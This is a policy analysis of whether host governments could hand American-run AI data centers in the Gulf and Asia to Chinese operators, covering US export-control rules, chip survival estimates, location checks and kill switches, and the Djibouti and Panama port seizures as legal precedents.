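Critics can reasonably ask why a Chinese company can buy an H200 for use in Shanghai but may need special permission to rent a large number of them in Johor. One answer is that the US government controls the quantity and terms of direct sales, and collects a 25% import duty on foreign-made chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. A handover abroad would give it neither that control nor that revenue.

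The easier policy is also limited to exports from the United States, and BIS still normally refuses permission to re-export the same chips to China or transfer them within it, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). A Chinese operator therefore couldn't use the policy to ship H200s home from a site it had taken over. The policy also doesn't cover chips as powerful as the GB300, which are the ones a Chinese operator would most want at the new Gulf sites. It might still slightly reduce the pressure for a handover, since a Chinese company that can buy H200s has less need for somebody else's.

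### Objections to the November rule

The rule has been costly for the cloud industry. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm thinks Chinese developers may respond by training their models at home and running them abroad. If they do, the rule will have made training harder for them, but they will still have a strong interest in foreign sites, mostly smaller ones.

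Some also object to how the government made the rule. It issued all 132 pages without first asking for public comment, using its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Companies already have to follow the rule and have until January 19, 2027 to comment on it. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, although BIS has to administer it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan he had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

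Opponents might also challenge the government's authority. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access because, he told Congress, the existing controls on physical exports did not cover it. The House has passed the bill but the Senate has not, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A data center company could argue that BIS has taken a power that Congress was still debating. BIS has a fairly good reply, which is that it already controls how buyers use sensitive goods and the new rule extends that control to one more use. That reply is weakest for chips that arrived before the rule, since their owners may have received them lawfully and may only be using them as they did before.

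Other critics say Washington is still too lenient. Some senators want Congress to review licenses for chip sales to China and want the Commerce Department to track chips after export. Better tracking would help most when someone secretly moves chips. It would add little in a handover, because the chips would stay at a known address and the change of operator would be hard to hide.

### What BIS can do to a company

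A company that breaks the rules faces fines of up to twice the value of the transaction, and individuals who break them deliberately can go to prison for up to 20 years. BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List or ban it from handling American goods altogether. Anyone who knows about a violation may not sell, finance, repair or otherwise service the goods involved. This last rule could matter a great deal after a handover because it would apply to the companies that supply spare parts and maintenance as well as the new operator.

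The Megaspeed affair shows that these powers can scare companies into acting even when their legal effect is uncertain. Chris McGuire, an export control specialist, said that putting Megaspeed on the Entity List had "ZERO effect" because the Commerce Department had left out a key provision, according to Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026). Yet DayOne moved to drop Megaspeed's subsidiary, perhaps because its investors were unlikely to check which provisions were missing.

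A host could reduce this problem by choosing an operator with little to lose from an American ban. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and buys American technology, so a ban would hurt it. Huawei is already under severe American restrictions, so another would hurt it less. It also has its own cloud software and has long worked in countries that the United States has pressed to exclude it. The Chinese companies that American law deters least may therefore be among those best able to run a site without American help.

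BIS also has to detect a handover. It can require reports from American suppliers, but it can't inspect a foreign data center without the host government's cooperation. Location checks built into chips might reveal that someone has moved them, but they can't show who has the administrator's password.

### What BIS can do to a government

A host government that has decided to bring in a Chinese operator can keep American inspectors out and tell its courts to ignore American orders. Washington would then have to pressure the country as a whole. The November rule lists measures Washington may use against countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status under export law. For the UAE, a lower status would mean losing the license-free access it gained in July.

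Import restrictions could be particularly useful because they hurt even a host that doesn't want more chips. In the invented example of a host's choice, a country that valued new American chips at only $1 billion would gain $400 million by switching if it faced an 80% chance of a $500 million penalty. Raising the penalty to $1 billion would erase that gain. Washington could easily impose a cost of that size on a major exporter to America. Malaysia sells the United States roughly $50 billion of goods a year, so a 2% duty would come to $5 billion over five years, and Malaysian exporters would bear part of it. The UAE sells much less to the United States, so the threat to its chip supply and military ties would matter more.

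Washington might not carry out these threats. Trump suggested in November that his commerce secretary may have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The year before, his administration had traded away the Affiliates Rule for easier access to rare earths. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) finds that Washington increasingly uses export controls as a tool of foreign policy and is focusing more on enforcement. A host might therefore hope that Beijing would bargain for an exception on its behalf, or that Washington would overlook a handover during a trade truce. But a president who treats export controls as a bargaining tool could also hurt the host by imposing new ones with little warning.

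So far, Malaysia has chosen to comply. In December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim called the restrictions "quite worrying" but said the situation was under control, and he asked two ministers to assess the effects, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). Complying will get harder on February 17, 2027, the deadline for data centers with large Chinese customers to get a license or cut those customers off. The Malaysian government will have to decide how closely to check that they do.

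## Could the data center keep running without American suppliers?

A host government that ignores American law still has to get the machines to work. A Chinese company could probably restart a site full of standard Nvidia servers within weeks or months, but it would have little use for one built on Google's own chips. The evidence on the first weeks after a handover comes from how cloud systems work, because no American company is publicly known to have left a large, working AI data center to a successor.

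### The first day

When a contract runs out, the two sides may have months to move customers, copy data and train new staff. But after a seizure or a sudden order from the US government, the American company may cut its connections within hours.

If the American company left abruptly, the site would first lose its control plane. If that software runs in another country, the company can disconnect the site without sending anyone there. Cloud companies usually design their machines to finish work in progress when the control plane fails, so some jobs might continue for a while. But nobody could start new jobs, add users or replace a broken machine with a spare. The company would also close its employees' accounts. Local technicians could still enter the building, but they might not have the passwords to administer the servers.

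Even if the chips kept working, customers could lose their data because of encryption. Cloud companies encrypt the data on their disks and often store the keys in a separate system. Once the company deletes a key, the data is unreadable even to someone holding the disk. A ministry that had left everything with the American company could lose its tax files this way, but one with its own keys and a backup elsewhere could recover its records.

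American developers could protect their closed models by deleting the weights stored at the site or the keys that decrypt them. This works only if they act before anyone has made a usable copy. Any models the new operator used instead would lack the safeguards of the American ones.

A small version of this happened in India in July 2025, when Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, a refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. The refinery's own machines were unaffected, but its staff could not use services that ran on Microsoft's servers.

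### Which sites could a new operator restart?

The answer depends on what the American company leaves behind.

| Type of site | Example | What remains | Could a new operator restart it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Nvidia servers | Humain's planned capacity in Saudi Arabia | Chips, servers, network and perhaps local staff | Probably, within weeks or months |
| A cloud company's own chips and software | Google in Visakhapatnam | Buildings, power and perhaps chips that need Google's software | Probably not, except as an empty building |
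| Space that the American company rents | Google in Elmina | Building, power and cooling | Only with its own machines |

Standard Nvidia servers are the easiest to restart because many companies know how to run them and several manufacturers sell similar machines. Much of the software is free, including the Linux operating system and PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models. Nvidia's basic drivers can run without contacting Nvidia. A new operator would normally erase the old system and install its own, as it would with second-hand servers.

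Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese companies have the experience needed to keep the data center running. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese phone maker Vivo, describes a cluster of thousands of AI chips on which engineers cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1%. They did this by fixing recurring faults and removing unreliable machines before large training runs.

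Google's chips are much harder to reuse because no other company offers a full replacement for the software that controls them. A Chinese operator would probably find the site's power supply more useful than its chips.

Microsoft's sites in the UAE fall in between. They have Nvidia chips, but Microsoft designs many of the surrounding servers and security components and runs everything through its own cloud software. A new operator might eventually get the chips working, but it could not simply take over Microsoft's cloud. It might have to rebuild much of the system, which could take many months.

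### The first months

Once the machines were running, the new operator would have to manage without Nvidia's technical support, and its paid software licenses would expire. The existing software would mostly keep working, but the operator might not receive fixes for newly discovered security flaws. Unpatched flaws are most dangerous in a public cloud, where an attacker can rent an account and try to reach other customers' data. A site that serves one ministry and has no connection to the internet can go longer without updates.

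The operator would also need engineers who can find faults quickly. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty at Meta. Ordinarily, all the chips in a large training run work in step, so one failure stops the whole job. With 100,000 chips, Meta had a failure about every 18 minutes and needed up to 10 minutes to restart, which left 8 minutes of useful work out of every 18, or 44%. Meta's engineers raised this to 80% by dividing the chips into groups and restarting only the group with the fault.

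Some faults are hard to notice because a damaged server can produce wrong numbers without reporting an error. Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by such faults to seven servers, and each investigation took from several hours to several days.

A Chinese operator without comparable tools might therefore waste more than half of a very large site if it used the whole site to train a single model. It would have far less trouble running finished models, because a broken server affects only the requests it is handling. The leading Chinese companies have some of the necessary skill, and ByteDance has published failure data from its own large training jobs. A host government that tried to run the site itself would probably have a harder time.

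### How many chips would still work after three years?

The best-known failure data come from Meta's training of Llama 3, a model it released in 2024. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives the totals: 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, on up to 16,384 H100 chips. Meta's own breakdown attributed 148 of these to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' high-bandwidth memory, or 220 together. A yearly failure rate follows in three steps:

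1. The chips ran for a combined 16,384 × 54 ÷ 365, or about 2,424 chip-years.
2. Dividing 220 faults by 2,424 gives a failure rate of about 9.1% a year.
3. If 9.1% of the remaining chips fail each year, 100,000 × 0.909³, or about 75,000, still work after three years.

This estimate assumes that every fault destroys a chip, that the failure rate stays constant, and that the chips are used as heavily as Meta's were. It also assumes that the operator has no spares but can move working chips out of broken servers. The data come from H100s, and newer chips, which use more power, may fail more or less often.

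Meta's newer data suggest a lower failure rate. On a training job with about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight chips in each server, that comes to about 10.5 interruptions a year for every 100 chips. Faults in the chips and their memory caused 32% of these interruptions, which implies that 3.3% of the chips would be lost each year. At that rate, about 90,000 of 100,000 chips would still work after three years.

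| Faults treated as permanent losses | Yearly loss | Working chips after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and their memory, newer Meta data | 3.3% | 90,000 |
| All hardware, newer Meta data | 8.2% | 77,000 |
| Chips and their memory, Llama 3 | 9.1% | 75,000 |
| All hardware, Llama 3 | 13.5% | 65,000 |

The rows for all hardware use Meta's finding that about 78% of the interruptions in each run came from hardware. These rows are probably too pessimistic, because a broken cable or disk doesn't destroy a chip and is fairly easy to replace.

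Meta's newer figures are not fully consistent. At the rate Salpekar and colleagues found with 32,000 chips, a site with 100,000 would have an interruption about every 50 minutes, not every 18. The 18-minute interval implies a rate nearly three times as high. At that rate, if chips and their memory caused the same share of the faults, the yearly loss would be about 9%, close to the Llama 3 figure.

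An interruption also doesn't always mean that a chip has died. According to *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from training failures, restarting the job on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance. In a separate study of 256 chips, restarting resolved 73%. If those shares applied to the Llama 3 faults, between 80,000 and 93,000 chips would survive. They may not apply exactly, since they include software failures, which a restart fixes more easily. The BlueLM engineers also found that machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair. Some of the faults in Meta's count may therefore be repeat failures of the same chips.

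IBM's experience suggests a worse outcome. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that 2% to 5% of IBM's hardware failed each month and that the vendor had to repair many of the failures. If each failure permanently removed a chip, 48,000 chips would remain after three years at the lower rate and 16,000 at the higher one. But IBM's figures cover all kinds of hardware failure, and many broken machines would need only an ordinary part.

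Probably 75,000 to 90,000 chips would survive if the operator had good technicians. Without them, the losses could be much larger. If the operator threw away an eight-chip server whenever one chip failed, only about 10,000 chips would remain at the Llama 3 failure rate and 45,000 at the newer one. Nvidia's latest racks link 72 chips and use liquid cooling, so they probably need more skilled maintenance.

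Obsolescence would set the site back more than chip failures would. Nvidia began selling the H100 in late 2022 and the GB300, which has about two and a half times its computing power, about three years later. If an operator started with 100,000 H100s and a quarter of them failed in that time, the remaining 75,000 would do the work of about 30,000 GB300s. They would also use more electricity for the same work. China can't supply comparable replacements in large numbers.

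A government could still run open-weight models on old chips for years, and such models keep getting better at a given size. Losing access to newer American chips matters most to an operator that wants to train leading models or compete with other cloud companies on price.

### Russia's leased aircraft

Russia's airlines kept expensive Western machines working without the makers' support. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were leasing more than 500 planes from foreign companies. The European Union ordered its leasing companies to end their contracts with Russian airlines by the end of March. Russia let its airlines keep the planes, and more than 400, worth about $10 billion, stayed in the country.

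Most Russian airliners kept flying after Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts in 2022. In August of that year, Reuters found that about 50 of Aeroflot's planes, or 15% of its fleet, had not flown since late July. Aeroflot was stripping some jets, including a nearly new Airbus A350, for spare parts. Russian airlines carried about 111 million passengers in 2021, 95 million in 2022 and roughly 112 million in 2024.

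This was expensive. Customs records that Reuters reviewed showed at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts reaching Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023, much of it through other countries. The Russian government also set aside about 300 billion rubles, more than $3 billion at the time, to buy planes from their foreign owners. The newest planes were the hardest to maintain. By October 2024, Russian airlines had reportedly grounded 34 of their 66 Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets, largely because they couldn't get the engines serviced.

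The planes suggest that a determined state can keep foreign machines running for years if it accepts higher costs and strips some for parts. They also suggest that the most advanced equipment has problems first, which would be a bad sign for a site full of GB300s.

The comparison with Russian airlines is too optimistic in other ways. A jet can stay useful for 25 years, whereas an AI chip loses much of its commercial value in about five. A jet also doesn't need authorization from a computer in another country to take off. Russian airlines had run the planes with their own pilots and mechanics before the sanctions, so they resemble Humain running its own Nvidia servers more than the UAE taking over a Microsoft site.

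The comparison with airlines is too pessimistic in one respect. An airline has to ground a plane when an important part wears out, because a failure could kill people, but a data center can keep using an unreliable chip until it breaks and usually loses only some work when it does.

### What can a location check prove?

Some American politicians want exported chips to report where they are. The most commonly proposed location check relies on the time a signal takes to travel. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a message to a chip. The chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply limits how far the chip can be from the server.

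Suppose a server in Abu Dhabi sends a message to a chip and receives a reply four milliseconds later. Light travels about 1,200 kilometers in that time, and the signal had to go both ways, so the chip is at most 600 kilometers away and can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, since the chip may be far away or nearby on a slow network.

Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that a worldwide location-checking system would need 100 to 500 servers, each costing about $25,000 a year. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, less than the price of four of the Blackwell modules Megaspeed's subsidiary bought. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* agrees that the cost is feasible, though not trivial. It recommends signal-based checks backed by physical inspections, but warns that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too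 little attention.

Even a perfect location check would miss a handover, because the chips wouldn't move. Tech Policy Press, which opposes mandatory tracking, similarly points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. If the new operator stopped the chips from responding to the checks, the missing responses might alert Washington.

### The Chip Security Act

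Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in March 2026. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes a move in July to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures in early December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026).

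*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the defense bill, whose text was released on December 8, would require businesses to track their chips. The House had not yet voted on it. Export control specialist Chris McGuire says the bill would also direct the Commerce Department to require licenses for remote access. This would help the department answer critics who say its November rule exceeded its powers.

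Chip tracking might affect a handover. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent to or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism could be a signal-based check, a regular inspection or a statement from a reliable company that all the chips are accounted for. The final law may differ from this version.

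The company's statement might be the most useful of these in a handover. An American company could make it only while it kept continuous, secure control over the chips, including their operation and repair, so it could no longer truthfully do so once a Chinese company took over. Huizenga's proposal would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of each chip's location and current end user. U.S. officials would then learn of the change from missing or altered paperwork rather than from the chip. Chips already abroad might escape these requirements until someone transferred them, though a change of operator may itself count as a transfer.

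### Nvidia's position

Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way into it. Nvidia argued that hackers could use such features too. Shortly before the statement, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over claims that its chips could track their location and shut down remotely. Schneier (2025) quotes the regulator's complaint in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*.

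Nvidia has become more willing to track its chips but still offers no way to disable them. In December 2025, it announced software that lets customers see where their chips are, and again denied having a kill switch, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*. In November 2026, after the Megaspeed scandal, it said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software, called Fleet Intelligence (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software checks the chips' identity and location for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it already covers more than 100,000 chips.

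In March 2026, Nvidia's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia has, however, decided to make a similar tool compulsory for some customers, which makes the association's claim harder to defend.

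### Should Washington be able to switch chips off?

A remote off switch would address a handover much more directly than a location check. If a Chinese company took over the Abu Dhabi campus, Washington could disable the chips wherever they were. Some researchers have proposed a milder version in which a chip works at full speed only while it has a valid digital license that somebody must renew.

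The Chip Security Act would not require a kill switch. The June text says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require one, but it does not go as far as Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the act, which says that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The text also leaves the department's other powers in place, so a future administration could still try to demand a switch under another law.

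An off switch would probably come too late for the chips already abroad. Nvidia says they don't have one, and a new operator would have no reason to install it. A switch could protect only sites whose chips had it when they arrived, so it would not cover most of the first Gulf machines.

Host countries have good reason to object, because a government that runs its hospitals or tax system on these chips would be giving a foreign power the ability to stop them. The United States showed in June, when it restricted Anthropic's models, that it may cut off access for reasons unrelated to anything the host did. A year earlier, Egan (2025) noted in *Global Compute and National Security* that even close allies were calling for computing power that did not come from the United States. Egan wants Washington to enforce export controls more strongly, but also to support privacy-preserving technology that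 would ease partners' worries about sovereignty.

Security is also a serious argument against a switch. If every chip had one, a stolen key or a design flaw could put data centers around the world at risk, including those in America. Cloud companies already have similar power over their own sites and protect it, but each controls only part of the world's computing power.

Supporters can reply that an off switch would make Washington more willing to export chips, since it would have less to fear from a handover. That could appeal to a host that wants a large site and has no plan to change operators, but it would appeal less to one that expects American policy to change every few months. The value of the switch therefore depends on whether Washington can convince hosts that it would use the switch only after a serious breach.

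An American cloud company that runs a site abroad can disconnect its control plane, so hosts already accept a kind of off switch. Some are trying to limit that power. An EU law proposed in June 2026 would make public bodies assess the sovereignty risks of their cloud services, according to A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development*. Microsoft has promised to go to court if anyone orders it to suspend its European cloud. It has also said it will keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary.

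A Gulf government might reasonably ask for the same promises. But a usable copy of Microsoft's code would remove one of the largest technical obstacles to running the site without Microsoft, whoever took over. Washington could ask that only an approved company be allowed to use the code, but it would have to rely on the host government to honor that after Microsoft left.

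## What happens when a state takes over foreign-built infrastructure?

Host governments tend to offer investors the best terms before construction starts. Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, explained this pattern, which he called the obsolescing bargain, in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. Before a mining company builds, the host competes with other countries for the investment and may offer low taxes and a long concession. Once the mine is working, the company can't move it elsewhere, and local staff have learned much of the work. The host can then raise taxes, demand a share or take the mine.

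Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* applies similar reasoning to data centers. A software business can move its staff and computing work, but a data center campus depends on a particular grid connection, water supply and set of permits. The firm sells legal advice to investors, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Still, the building, substation and cooling system fit Vernon's theory well.

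### Do the chips change the bargain?

The chips fit the theory less well because they age quickly. Suppose a hypothetical site cost $10 billion, with $6 billion spent on chips that lose their value evenly over five years and $4 billion on buildings and power equipment that lose theirs evenly over twenty. A host that seized the site after one year would get equipment and buildings worth $8.6 billion. After five years, the buildings and power equipment would be worth $3 billion and the chips would have no value left.

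A mine's owner has little to offer once the mine is running, but an American data center company can offer newer chips every year or two, so its bargaining power partly recovers before each delivery. Similarly, in a 1987 study of American-owned factories in developing countries, the political scientist Stephen Kobrin found that the owners did not generally lose bargaining power over time as the owners of mines and oil fields did.

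Because the chips lose value so quickly, the risk of a takeover is probably greatest soon after the last large delivery that the host expects to need. An investor can reduce this risk by delivering chips in stages, as the builders of the Abu Dhabi campus plan to do. But a cloud company can't deliver the next generation of chips unless Nvidia sells them and the US government allows the export. If either refuses for its own reasons, the company loses its best argument for keeping the site.

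### Djibouti and DP World

Djibouti's seizure of the Doraleh container terminal is the port case most like the feared handover of data centers. DP World, a port company owned by the government of Dubai, won the concession in 2006 and built the terminal. It ran the terminal but owned a third of the joint venture that held the concession. Port de Djibouti SA (PDSA), the country's port company, owned the rest.

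Djibouti first tried to end the contract through arbitration, accusing DP World of bribing an official to win the concession. A London tribunal rejected the accusation in 2017. Later that year, Djibouti passed a law that let the government renegotiate or end contracts for strategic infrastructure. It seized the terminal on February 23, 2018, and put a new state company in charge of managing it.

China Merchants, a Chinese state-owned group, is not publicly known to have become the terminal's operator. But it owned 23.5% of PDSA, and Djibouti's government owned the rest, according to Dubai Media Office's *Arbitration tribunal rejects Djibouti Port Company's bid to escape contract*. China Merchants bought those shares years before the seizure, so it already had an indirect stake of about 16% in the terminal (23.5% of two thirds) while DP World was running it. It had also helped develop a rival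 port nearby, which opened in 2017. Doraleh is therefore good evidence that a host will remove a foreign operator while a Chinese company is expanding nearby, but weak evidence that the host will hire that company as the replacement.

DP World won most of the rulings that followed, all from tribunals of the London Court of International Arbitration.

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The concession was still valid despite the seizure. |
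| 2019 | Djibouti had to pay $385 million for breaking the terminal's exclusive rights by developing other container facilities with China Merchants, and $148 million in unpaid royalties, plus interest. |
| 2020 | Djibouti had to restore DP World's rights within two months or pay damages. |
| 2021 | PDSA had wrongfully tried to end the joint venture agreement and transfer its shares to the state. |
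| 2025 | The seizure was unlawful, but PDSA owed no damages for it. |

Both sides claimed to have won in 2025. allAfrica's *Judicial Setback for DP World before the London Court of International Arbitration* (2025), a statement from Djibouti's side, called the award a "particularly significant victory" because DP World had sought nearly $1 billion from PDSA. Dubai Media Office's *London Court confirms Djibouti acted illegally in seizing DP World-built terminal* stressed that the seizure was unlawful. The tribunal did not hold PDSA liable because the government had caused the harm, and it awarded PDSA procedural costs, according to India Seatrade News.

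An American company could face the same problem in the Gulf, where its partner may be a state-linked company such as G42 or Humain. If the government removes the American company, the partner might owe it nothing under their contract, which the government might not have signed.

DP World says it holds awards of about $685 million against Djibouti's government and is still pursuing claims of around $1 billion against the government and China Merchants. Nearly nine years after the seizure, there is no public record that Djibouti has paid anything. Djibouti also didn't comply with the 2020 ruling that required it to restore DP World's rights.

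Enforcing the awards has been difficult partly because the joint venture is a Djiboutian company. Djibouti's courts put it under an administrator, who said she had not authorized the lawyers trying to collect one of the awards in the United States. In 2024 an American appeals court sent the case back to a lower court to examine whether the lawyers could act for the company. A host country that can take over a data center may also be able to take over the local company that would sue for it.

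### Panama and CK Hutchison

In Panama, a Chinese-linked company lost its ports, and the outside pressure came from Washington. A subsidiary of the Hong Kong conglomerate CK Hutchison had run Balboa and Cristóbal, at the two ends of the canal, since 1997. It renewed its concession for 25 years in 2021, according to Newsroom Panama's *China Via CK Hutchison is Claiming More than $1.5 Billion from Panama* (2026).

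In 2025 President Trump accused China of "running" the Panama Canal. CK Hutchison agreed to sell most of its ports business, including the two Panamanian ports, to a group that included the American investment firm BlackRock. The Chinese government halted the deal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Panama also had complaints about money. The Maritime Executive's *Panama Court Finds CK Hutchison's Port Terminal Concession Unconstitutional* reports that auditors blamed irregularities for $300 million in lost public money since 2021 and roughly $1.2 billion since 1997. In late January 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the law that had approved the contract. Free Malaysia Today's *CK Hutchison launches arbitration over Panama Canal port ruling* (2026) quotes the court as finding a "disproportionate bias in favour of the company".

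The government occupied both terminals on February 23, less than four weeks after news of the ruling. CK Hutchison says Panama also took equipment, technology, employees and protected documents. A subsidiary of the Danish shipping group Maersk now runs Balboa, and the port arm of MSC, another shipping company, runs Cristóbal. Both have 18-month contracts, which the government can extend while it prepares a new tender, according to Newsroom Panama's *The Administration of the Ports of Balboa and Cristóbal is Ruled Out* (2026).

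CK Hutchison and its subsidiary have brought three arbitration cases:

- The subsidiary is claiming at least $2 billion from Panama under the concession contract.
- CK Hutchison itself is claiming more than $1.5 billion from Panama under an investment treaty. The two claims concern the same ports, so it probably couldn't collect both in full.
- The subsidiary is also pursuing Maersk in London for taking over the facilities. Maersk denies that it is liable, according to JURIST's *Hong Kong multinational brings arbitration proceedings against Maersk*.

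As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that any tribunal has awarded damages or that Panama has paid compensation. In November, Panama's cabinet approved a $3.9 million contract with a law firm to defend the treaty case, according to La Prensa's *MEF pagará $3.8 millones a firma internacional por arbitraje con CK Hutchison* (2026).

The ports don't have a permanent operator yet. Maersk wants to run them and has asked the government for a timetable, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *Maersk ratifica su interés de operar de forma permanente los puertos* (2026). The canal authority is planning two new ports but has ruled out taking over existing concessions for now, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *El Canal proyecta dos nuevos puertos y descarta, por ahora, asumir otros* (2026).

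Panama's case shows that a small country under pressure from a great power, in this case the United States, can remove an operator with decades left on its contract. It does not show that Beijing could bring about a similar removal. China threatened that Panama would pay a "heavy price", but that didn't get the ports back. Panama also had experienced replacements ready, and a government that wanted to replace Microsoft's cloud within four weeks would have a much harder job.

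A Chinese company that took over a data center could face a compensation claim from the old operator, like the one against Maersk, on top of any American penalties. But Maersk could afford to dispute the claim, and it still wants to stay in Panama.

### What could an American company claim?

An American company that lost a data center would probably look first at its contracts. Large international contracts often send disputes to arbitrators in a neutral city, as Microsoft's agreement with G42 does. Contract claims are most useful when the party that broke the contract also signed it. DP World had difficulty with PDSA because this was not the case.

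An investment treaty lets a foreign company bring a claim directly against the host government, even if the two have no contract. Most such treaties protect investors against expropriation without compensation. Direct expropriation means the state takes the property, for example by sending police to occupy the site. Indirect expropriation leaves the company as the owner on paper but removes most of the property's value. A government could do this to a data center by canceling its operating permit.

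Quinn Emanuel gives the example of Bear Creek, a Canadian mining company. After local protests, Peru revoked the decree that the company's silver project depended on, and a tribunal found that this was an indirect expropriation. The tribunal awarded only about $18 million, which covered what the company had spent, because the mine had never opened and its future profits were too uncertain to include. An American company that lost a half-built data center might also be unable to recover its expected profits.

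Treaties usually also promise "fair and equitable treatment", which means the host must not act arbitrarily and must respect expectations it created through specific commitments. Spain has faced more than fifty treaty claims since it cut its renewable energy subsidies. Investors who relied on specific promises did better than those who relied on a general law. A written assurance that a company may operate a particular data center for 20 years would therefore protect the company better than a minister's speech welcoming AI investment.

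WilmerHale's *Data Centers in Dispute* (2026) expects claims when governments approve data centers and then withdraw the permits or tax benefits. It reports that one project in Chile had its permits partly revoked and underwent a major redesign because of environmental concerns. *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026) discusses treaty protection against having to transfer technology as a condition of investment. That protection might matter if a host state demanded the code for an American company's control plane.

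### Would national security excuse a takeover?

Many modern treaties have an exception for essential security, and a host state that removed an American operator would probably use it. Some exceptions are "self-judging", meaning the state largely decides for itself whether its security requires the measure. A tribunal may then ask only whether the state acted in good faith. Other exceptions let the tribunal examine the state's reasons more closely.

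A host government would have a fairly strong argument for a takeover if it wanted domestic control over military computing, especially if it treated all foreign operators alike. Its argument would be weaker if it called foreign control dangerous and then hired a Chinese company.

Huawei brought a treaty case against Sweden in 2022 for excluding it from the country's 5G network on security grounds, and Quinn Emanuel lists the case as pending. If Sweden wins, governments that exclude American operators could make the same security argument.

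A host might also act on a court ruling, as Panama did. IISD's *Panama Faces USD 2 Billion Claim* (2026) says the case raises the question of how much tribunals should defer to a country's highest court. A state normally can't use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty. But a tribunal might be more sympathetic to the state if the court had found a genuine defect in the contract than if it had found one only after the government wanted the site.

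### Which host countries have a treaty with the United States?

The United States is party to more than 40 bilateral investment treaties, according to Quinn Emanuel. It has treaties with Bahrain, where Amazon runs data centers, and with Egypt, but it is not known to have one in force with the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Malaysia or Indonesia. So American companies lack the direct protection of such a treaty in most of the countries where a handover would matter most.

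A company can sometimes get around this with a holding company in a third country. For example, an American firm that owns its Emirati data center through a British subsidiary might be able to bring a claim under Britain's investment treaty with the UAE. Treaties between the Netherlands and Malaysia, Germany and Saudi Arabia, and Singapore and Indonesia might offer similar routes. This is harder in India because it has ended most of its older treaties since 2017, and its model treaty requires investors to spend years in Indian courts before going to arbitration.

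The company has to arrange this early. In 2011, after Australia announced plain packaging for cigarettes, Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary and then sued under Australia's treaty with Hong Kong. The tribunal dismissed the case as an abuse of rights because Philip Morris had reorganized when the dispute was foreseeable. Some treaties also deny protection to a holding company that does no real business in its home country.

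To bring a treaty claim, the holding company must own what the host state takes. If a British subsidiary owns the building and its American parent owns the chips, the claim might cover only the building.

### Why would the company get money and not the data center?

Tribunals can sometimes order a state to restore an investor's rights, but they cannot enforce the order themselves. They usually award money instead, because the winner can try to collect it in other countries.

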